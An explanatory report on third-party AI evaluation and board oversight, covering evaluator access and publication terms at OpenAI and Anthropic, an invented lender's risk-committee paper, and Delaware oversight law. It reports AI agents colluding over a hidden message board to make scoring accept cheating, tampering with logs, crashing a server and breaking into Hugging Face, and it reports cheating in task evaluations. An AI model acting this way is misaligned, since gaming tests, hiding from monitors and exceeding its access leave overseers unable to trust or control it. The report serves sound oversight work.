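OpenAI may widen access later, but pre-approval is a problem now because an employee with a concern may not want management to know about the conversation. The dismissals of three safety researchers make this more pressing. One of the three was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak and colleagues warn that fear and unclear rules weaken "third-party accountability".

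### Time

The time evaluators get ranges from days to months. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's first assessment at Anthropic took less than one person-month.

A fixed evaluation period is easy to budget for, but the developer's systems may change soon after the evaluators leave. A flexible period lets evaluators investigate unexpected findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents, and periodic reviews only where continuous assessment isn't feasible yet. They also mention unannounced visits, which give developers less chance to prepare. Continuous assessment needs more evaluators than now exist, and evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may become reluctant to embarrass them.

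The computing time allowed in a test also affects its result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit. A test that stopped at 10 million would have made the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was.

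Evaluators also need time to read what they collect. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People who reviewed the successes found that some involved cheating, and the estimate without them was about six hours.

### Security

Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor or lose them to hackers. On-site work increases the risk of leaks to competitors, because visitors overhear conversations and see things outside their task, but it can reduce the risk of hacking. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, and a thief could use them too. On site, the developer can provide the computers, record what the evaluators open and check what they take out.

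Other industries have solved similar problems. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems. For a year after leaving their agency, senior American bank examiners can't take a job at some of the banks they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest comparable waiting periods before an evaluator joins a competitor. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might leak less than an employee who can change companies without waiting.

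Security rules can also hide embarrassing facts. OpenAI reasonably screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but each person also needs OpenAI's approval. A contract should limit refusals to stated reasons and let the evaluator report how many people the company refused.

### The right to publish

OpenAI's terms have changed noticeably in a year. In the contract excerpts it published in November 2025, evaluators had to submit any publication for its written approval. Confidential information included everything its unreleased models produced and the terms of the contract itself, so evaluators couldn't freely tell readers what they had agreed to. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy, and it cited several reports it had approved.

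Under the November 2026 agreements, Transluce has editorial control over its report and can describe the conditions it worked under. OpenAI can still ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing specific about models OpenAI may be using for its own research. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

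Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic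 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a plausible reason, since a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a competitor do the same. But a reader can't check whether each redaction was necessary and has to trust METR's judgement more than its evidence. METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. NPR notes that some people in the field still responded to the report by calling for new regulation.

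The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Arrangement | People and time | What the evaluators see | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people; ongoing | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact sensitive information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people; four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Nothing from staff conversations without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
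| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | No results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI, two assessments planned | Not announced | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI's general publication protocols |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The model's internal activity | Mainly writes for OpenAI's researchers |

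Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements because the company made them voluntarily, but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, which never defined how much access an outside evaluator should have.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. A buyer can ask any evaluator to do the same and to explain any minimum condition that the job didn't meet.

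METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes another arrangement, which METR tried with four companies in early 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then published a joint report. METR can be franker in the private reports than in a public one, but outsiders can't tell how much franker.

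### Correcting errors and following up

A company should see the draft because outside evaluators may get facts wrong. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct facts without influencing the conclusions. Suppose a draft reports that a lender's filter missed 36 harmful replies. If the lender shows that its policy allowed two of them, the evaluator should change the figure to 34 and record why. If the lender asks the evaluator to drop the comparison between English and Spanish because it will worry directors, the evaluator should refuse.

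METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good model for recording such changes. METR has reviewed several since October 2025. For the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and a draft of an internal review. METR reports that Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR updated its review when it expected Anthropic to revise the section. METR (2026) published both versions of the review with an appendix on the differences, which lets readers see how its view changed. It promised another update if the revised section contained changes that materially affected its opinion.

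Companies also want time to fix a weakness before the public learns of it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI included this in the principles it published for assessors in September. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but the contract should set a date after which the evaluator may publish even if the company hasn't fixed the flaw. Charnock and colleagues mention a clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would bring back the problem of commissioned tests being made public only when the result is good.

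They also want a senior employee to be accountable for responding to the findings, and they want serious or unresolved findings to go to the board. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then directly to the board's safety committee. Brundage and colleagues propose that the conclusions lapse automatically under certain conditions, such as a change to the model.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

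The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how access and time restrict what an evaluator can conclude. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days in July and August 2026. One of the three summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. Some cooperated for days to make the test's scoring system accept cheating and tried to tamper with logs.

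The transcripts are good evidence of the agents' cooperation and of what they wrote about their aims, but weaker evidence of causes. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't change one condition and see whether the model behaved differently. The investigators also had no direct access to relevant infrastructure data, which they could have used to check the transcripts independently.

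The three investigators were on site for six days, which gave them at most 18 working days between them, or one for every 67 agents. They therefore left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also concentrated on the week OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident, so the report can't show how common such behaviour was at other times.

The investigators had some freedom, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved too limited. In beSpacific's copy of the full report (2026), they state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A board could reasonably act on the finding that the agents had cooperated, but should ask for further experiments before accepting any explanation of why.

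### What rules require

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models are expected to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own testing. The Code allows exceptions, for instance if a developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. It calls for giving evaluators appropriate access but doesn't define that access in detail.

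The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. Draft rules from 2026 would give it access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and to everything a developer's employees can reach. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, called this a meaningful step because tests over the internet miss some large-scale risks.

Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois' SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules, including a bill to put evaluators inside frontier laboratories, but none had become law by early December 2026. None of these rules gives a business customer such as the lender the right to send in an evaluator.

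### What a smaller buyer can commission

The lender can't place a team at its model developer, but it can show an outside evaluator everything on its own side. It wants the evaluator to check whether a replacement filter flags at least 90% of harmful replies in both English and Spanish. The terms below are invented.

| Step | The lender's terms |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | A university laboratory with Spanish-speaking debt advisers, and no work for the filter's vendor in the past three years |
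| Scope | The 90% claim in each language, plus one week in which the testers look for whatever they like |
| Access | A test copy of the assistant, the repayment policy, and interviews with any employee, without a manager present |
| Sample | The laboratory draws the questions from the lender's records; the lender removes personal details afterwards |
| Time | Eight weeks |
| Security | The lender's laptops; the laboratory deletes its copies after a year |
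| Publication | The full report goes to the risk committee and the auditor on the day the lender's managers get it; the laboratory may publish the detection rates |
| Errors | The lender has ten working days to point out factual mistakes in the draft; the report lists every change |
| Follow-up | A retest on new replies at a price fixed now; the conclusion lapses if the filter or the model changes |

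The lender can estimate a fair price before it asks for bids. It wants 200 harmful replies in each language. If 4% of replies are harmful, as in its validator's test, somebody has to read about 5,000 replies per language. At two minutes each, reading 10,000 replies across the two languages takes 333 hours, which costs about $50,000 at $150 an hour.

A bid of $12,000 at the same rate would pay for 80 hours. In that time, the testers could read 2,400 replies and find about 48 harmful ones in each language. To support the 90% claim, the filter would have to flag all 48. A filter that really catches 95% of harmful replies would pass this test in a given language only about 9% of the time, compared with about 70% for the larger test. The cheaper evaluation would probably fail a good filter, or lead somebody to relax the pass mark.

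If the lender can't afford the full test, it could test only Spanish, where its validator found the worst results, or share the cost with other customers of the vendor. It could also pay for a methodology review of its own test, but the reviewers should regrade some of the conversations themselves.

From its suppliers, the lender can ask for evaluations that others have already done. Each report should state the claim and the exact system, as the lender's own test report does. OpenAI's playbook suggests further questions for the model developer and the filter's vendor:

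- How much time, money and computing did the evaluators have, and how many attempts?
- How did they try to draw out the worst behaviour?
- How did they check for cheating, refusals and faulty questions?

The lender should add its own questions about what the supplier refused to show or removed from the report. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits. A supplier that declines to answer should at least explain which secret the answer would reveal.

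The reports from Apollo, METR and Transluce will be worth reading if the lender's assistant runs on an OpenAI model. Transluce's restriction to released models matters little to the lender, which uses a released model. But Transluce is examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, and none of the evaluators plans to ask about payment holidays.

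## Putting the case to the risk committee and keeping it current

The invented lender's assistant is already answering customers, and the university laboratory won't report until March. The risk committee therefore has to make a decision based on existing evidence when it meets on 17 December 2026. It has four choices.

| Decision | When it fits | What the minutes should record |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports the claim for the whole intended use, and directors accept the residual risk (the risk that remains once the safety methods are working) | The residual risk they accepted, and when approval lapses |
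| Approve with limits | The evidence supports the claim for part of the use | Each limit, who enforces it, and what would lift it |
| Ask for more evidence | A particular test could change the decision | The test, its deadline, and what the assistant may do meanwhile |
| Refuse | The claim is false, or the harm would be unacceptable even if the claim were true | The reason, and how customers will get answers instead |

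A live system keeps running while the committee waits for more evidence. If the directors ask for a six-week test without restricting the assistant in the meantime, they have in effect approved another 1.3 million conversations.

### A specimen committee paper

The head of risk's paper is two pages long, because directors may get hundreds of pages before a meeting. *More Perspectives from the Audit Committee* (2026), which draws lessons from a report on committee members' views, lists better presentations first. Any director who wants the auditor's file can still read it. The grades below use the five-step ladder for research, and how well the research fits the use is recorded separately. All the entries are invented.

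| Customer-service assistant | Paper for the risk committee, 17 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Approve with limits until 31 March 2027 |
| Claim | At 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations give a customer harmful financial advice (advice that costs them $25 or more, or a missed payment on their credit record, when our policy would have spared them) |
| System and use | The model release live since 20 November, with the filter, instructions and review procedure in use on 7 December. It answers written questions about existing personal loans, in about 900,000 conversations a month |
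| Main evidence | People read 4,800 random live conversations from 7–13 December and found one harmful. The true rate is below 0.99 in 1,000. Step 5, close fit |
| Filter | It flagged 164 of 200 harmful replies (82%), and only 64% of those in Spanish. The safety case had assumed at least 90%. Step 5, close fit |
| Attacks | One sentence used to produce a false promise in nine of ten attempts. Since 7 December, customers who ask about payment holidays have seen a fixed text from the account system. The sentence then failed 30 times out of 30. Step 5, close fit, but only 20 hours of new attacks |
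| Who checked | The validator drew the sample and regraded 500 conversations. We paid the outside attackers. Nobody outside the company has checked the main result |
| Not tested | The end of the month, when most payments fall due. Customers who missed a payment that day, who still reach the assistant until our records update overnight: about 900 conversations a month, but only five in the sample |
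| Residual risk | About 190 customers a month get harmful advice, and the number could be as high as 890. At $80 each, they lose $15,000 to $71,000 |
| Dissent | Validator: "Approve for 60 days only. The developer has already changed the model once without our noticing." Head of digital service: "The new sample met the limit, so finding 3 on the filter should drop from high to medium." Head of compliance: "Spanish speakers now wait 14 minutes for answers that others get at once" |
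| Conditions | Customers in arrears go to an employee, as do Spanish speakers who ask about payments, fees or payment holidays. People read 500 random conversations a week. The head of digital service improves the filter by 29 January |
| Approval lapses | On 31 March, or at once if the developer changes the model, anyone changes the filter or repayment policy without a retest, the assistant gets a new use, or a weekly sample contains two or more harmful conversations. The head of risk may then run a restricted version for up to 21 days |

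The two figures for residual risk come from the same test. One harmful conversation in 4,800 would mean about 190 in 900,000, and the upper limit of 0.99 in 1,000 would mean about 890. A director who saw only the lower figure could think the lender knew the rate far more precisely than it does.

The dissenters wrote their own entries, so the head of risk couldn't soften them. The head of compliance's objection matters because the limit that protects Spanish speakers from bad advice also gives them slower service. The directors may decide to pay for more Spanish-speaking staff until the filter improves.

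The weekly sample of 500 conversations can reveal a large rise in the rate of harmful conversations, but it can't show that the claim is true. Two or more harmful conversations in the sample trigger a review. This will happen in about 0.5% of weeks if the true rate is 1 in 4,800, and in about 59% of weeks if the rate rises to 4 in 1,000.

### Questions for directors

PwC's *Your Q3 audit committee guide* (2026) advises audit committees to understand how their companies govern higher-risk AI uses and critical suppliers. A manager can answer a question about governance by describing a policy, which is harder to do with the questions below.

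| Question | An answer that should worry directors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and which is running today? | "They're essentially the same" | Somebody has assumed what a test should establish |
| How many customers will this harm next month? | "Very few" | Nobody has estimated it, or the estimate is unwelcome |
| What result would have made you recommend refusal? | "We were always confident it would pass" | The team may have set the threshold after seeing the result |
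| Who disagrees with this recommendation? | "Everyone is aligned" | Nobody looked for dissent, or staff don't feel free to express it |
| What did you leave untested, and why? | "We covered everything" | No test does |
| How would we learn that the filter had stopped working? | "Customers would complain" | Customers often can't tell that advice is wrong |
| Who can switch the assistant off tonight, and when did they last practise? | "We would call a meeting" | At 30,000 conversations a day, each hour of delay matters |
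| Did the auditors see this paper before we did, and what did they want changed? | "We briefed them verbally" | The auditors can't object to a sentence they haven't read |

### What Delaware law expects of directors

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight known as Caremark, after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings major risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Company charters often include clauses that protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions. But a Caremark breach is disloyalty, and The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that these clauses don't cover disloyalty.

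*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the leading case on product safety, arose after listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people and a shareholder sued the directors. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety. Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations showed what its managers were doing, but not that the board was overseeing safety.

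Boeing's directors faced similar claims after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. No board committee had the specific task of overseeing aircraft safety (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, *Boeing*, 2021). Where the minutes didn't mention safety, the court inferred that the directors hadn't discussed it. The parties settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee.

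In January 2024, a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. This time the judge dismissed the case (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Safety had been on the agenda of every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Boeing also aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours. The shareholders filled 95 pages with problems from the board's own reports, but the judge declined to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

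Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) sets out the court's test for a red flag. The warning must reach the directors, clearly signal illegality or impending serious damage to the company, and be closely connected to the harm that follows. The directors must also have consciously ignored it. Debevoise adds that Boeing's records helped its directors because they gave each risk's diagnosis, its owner and the company's response. The lender's paper should include the same details for each risk.

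The legal standard is a low one for judging whether a safety method works, because a committee can meet it and still approve a system on poor evidence. Boeing's directors met often and read a great deal, and employees still left out the four bolts that should have held the door plug.

The standard may also vary between judges. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast the Boeing ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. According to the claim, the bank's directors knew about an illegal practice but took a year and a half to end it while they looked for ways to replace the revenue. The court let the claim proceed. If the lender's committee learned that the assistant's false promises broke consumer law and left it running to save on staff, its position would look more like that of Regions Bank's directors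 than that of Boeing's.

None of these rulings found a director liable, because each decided only whether a lawsuit could continue. The CLS Blue Sky Blog describes a July 2025 case involving Meta as perhaps the first trial of a Caremark claim against a public company's director. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim about AI oversight, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) notes that companies increasingly use AI for the monitoring that boards depend on. If a language model graded the lender's weekly sample, directors would need evidence about that model too.

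### Why auditors need a direct line

At both Blue Bell and Boeing, employees knew about problems that the board didn't. Blue Bell's managers gave the board favourable information about food safety but withheld important reports that were much less favourable. Weinstein and colleagues note that Boeing's internal system for safety complaints had no link to the board, so engineers' concerns never reached the directors.

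The lender's internal auditors could have the same problem. If they report that eight findings were closed without a retest, but the report goes through the head of digital service, the committee may read only that "all findings are closed", which matches the records but omits the lack of retests.

A direct line means that internal and external auditors send their reports to the committee on the day managers get them, and regularly meet the directors without managers present. The committee should also decide who leads internal audit, what that person earns and whether the company keeps its outside evaluator. Otherwise, the managers under examination could punish either one for an unwelcome report. External auditors also need the line so they can tell directors if managers narrowed the scope of their work or refused them access.

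### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Few board committees have as much formal power over AI as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these terms when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice. He also said that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This suggests that the power is real, but OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the committee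 requested the two delays, so outsiders can't tell whether it caught something that OpenAI's staff had missed.

NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its researchers' concerns. This is good evidence about the researchers, but it doesn't show that the committee intervened.

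Not For Private Gain has several doubts about the committee's independence:

- Every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The same person could therefore have to consider delaying a product in one role and promoting its sales in the other.
- OpenAI had promised that a second director would sit only on the foundation's board by late October 2026, but hadn't named one when the group wrote in September. Paul Christiano's recent appointment to the foundation's board may have filled that place, if he doesn't sit on the company's board too.
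- Two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.
- The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the company.

Musk's lawyer made a similar point about staff in court, arguing that the foundation hired employees only a month before the trial and that they mainly worked on grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He was arguing against OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. OpenAI could answer the question about staff by publishing how many people work for the committee.

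It is also not publicly known whether the committee heard about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. The committee's power to delay models depends on how quickly staff report incidents to it.

### How prepared committees and internal auditors are

Most audit committees say they are still learning to oversee AI. Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, surveyed close to 250 committee chairs and members for Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2026). Of these, 82% described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited, and 70% named technology, including AI, as the skill their committee most needed. Both sponsors stand to gain if committees want more help, but directors have little reason to exaggerate their own weakness.

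Internal auditors are also uneasy, at least about fraud. The Internal Audit Foundation and AuditBoard, a company that sells audit software, surveyed more than 370 audit executives. BriefGlance's *Audit Leaders Sound Alarm on AI Fraud as Corporate Defenses Lag* (2026) reports that 85% considered AI-driven fraud a moderate to high risk, while fewer than four in ten thought their departments could handle it. The survey doesn't measure readiness for the lender's problem, because testing an output filter takes different skills from spotting a forged invoice.

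Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. Such an assessment could be a thorough test or a check that a policy exists. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, suggests that policy checks are common, since most organisations have an AI policy and far fewer test whether it works. The lender's directors should ask which kind of assessment their auditors do. If nobody on the committee can follow the answer, the committee should hire an adviser who reports to it and not to the managers.

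### Events that void evidence

An approval can become outdated long before it expires, so the lender assigns someone to watch for each event that could undermine the evidence and decides in advance what to redo if it happens.

| Event | Who watches | Evidence in doubt | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Engineers compare release names daily and run 300 standard questions weekly | The live sample, the attack notes and the filter's detection rate | All three tests |
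| Changed filter or settings | The engineer who manages the filter | Detection and false alarm rates | A test on new harmful replies in each language; a new live sample if either rate gets worse |
| Changed repayment policy | The policy's owner | Answers and grading instructions on the changed points | Questions about the change, and a search for old documents |
| New use or new group of customers | The head of risk, who signs every new inventory entry | Everything, for that use | A new claim and a full validation |
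| Incident | The complaints team and the human reviewers | Any test that suggested it wouldn't happen | Find the cause, search for similar cases and test the fix |
| Newly known weakness | The validator, who checks research, supplier notices and debt forums weekly | The attack notes | Try the weakness within two working days |
| Heavier workload for reviewers | The operations manager | The share of bad replies that reviewers correct | Regrade a sample of the replies they released |

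A small change needn't restart the whole approval process. For example, the filter vendor's January update did no worse than the old version in the validator's retest, so the approval continued with the same limits.

People often recognise incidents late. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that agents were exchanging messages between supposedly separate test environments, but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. The messages in May already cast doubt on any evidence that the environments kept agents apart. Under a rule that suspends approval after such an event, somebody would have had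 to re-examine that evidence.

A yearly review doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, promises a review at least once a year, but by September 2026 OpenAI hadn't updated it for 17 months. OpenAI was also supposed to update the framework before any model reached "critical" capability, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company rated its Astra model critical for cybersecurity before making the update. In August, OpenAI announced new safeguards and an update to the framework.

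### An update without notice

Suppose the committee approves the lender's paper. On Monday 8 February 2027, the assistant answers 276 of the 300 standard questions correctly, or 92%, down from 97% a week earlier. The release name in the lender's records hasn't changed, but a score below 94% triggers an investigation, so the validator reads the 24 wrong answers and finds that 15 concern late fees.

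The head of risk asks the developer what happened but doesn't wait for the reply. That evening, engineers replace the assistant's own answers about late fees with fixed, approved ones. On Tuesday, the developer confirms that it changed the model on 3 February but kept the old release name, so the daily comparison of names missed the change. Under the paper's terms, approval lapsed on 3 February, and the lender has until 1 March to run a restricted version. The validator reviews the evidence.

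| Evidence | Does it still stand? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in arrears and Spanish speakers reach an employee | Yes; the account system routes them | 50 trial log-ins on Tuesday |
| The fixed text on payment holidays and the $40 limit on waivers | Yes; ordinary software enforces both | Try to get past each on Tuesday |
| The alert when the filter stops | Yes; it uses stored bad replies | None |
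| The filter's detection rate | Doubtful; the new version may word its mistakes differently | Test it on 200 new harmful replies by 24 February |
| The attack notes | No | Retry the old sentences on Tuesday; 20 hours of new attacks by 19 February |
| The December sample and the residual risk based on it | No | Read 4,800 new conversations by 24 February |

The developer can't restore the old version. If it could, the December evidence would apply again, provided nothing else had changed.

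By Wednesday, staff have read 500 random conversations from 3 to 8 February and found two harmful ones, both about late fees. An assistant exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would produce two or more in a sample this size about 9% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the claim is false. But the head of risk keeps the restrictions because the lender needs evidence that the claim is true and no longer has any.

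The lender also uses the sample to estimate the damage. The assistant handled about 180,000 conversations in those six days. At two in 500, it gave about 720 customers harmful advice, though the true number could be from 90 to 2,600. The complaints team searches the conversations for mentions of late fees and contacts the customers who got wrong answers.

The new sample of 4,800, drawn after the engineers fixed the late-fee answers, contains one harmful conversation. The filter still catches 81% of harmful replies, and the attackers find nothing new. On 25 February, the committee renews its approval of the assistant until 31 March, provided that late-fee answers stay fixed until the new version passes a test on them. It also asks the lender's lawyers to negotiate ten working days' notice of any model change, and the engineers to run the 300 questions every day. A daily run would probably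 have revealed the change on 4 February and spared about 480 customers.
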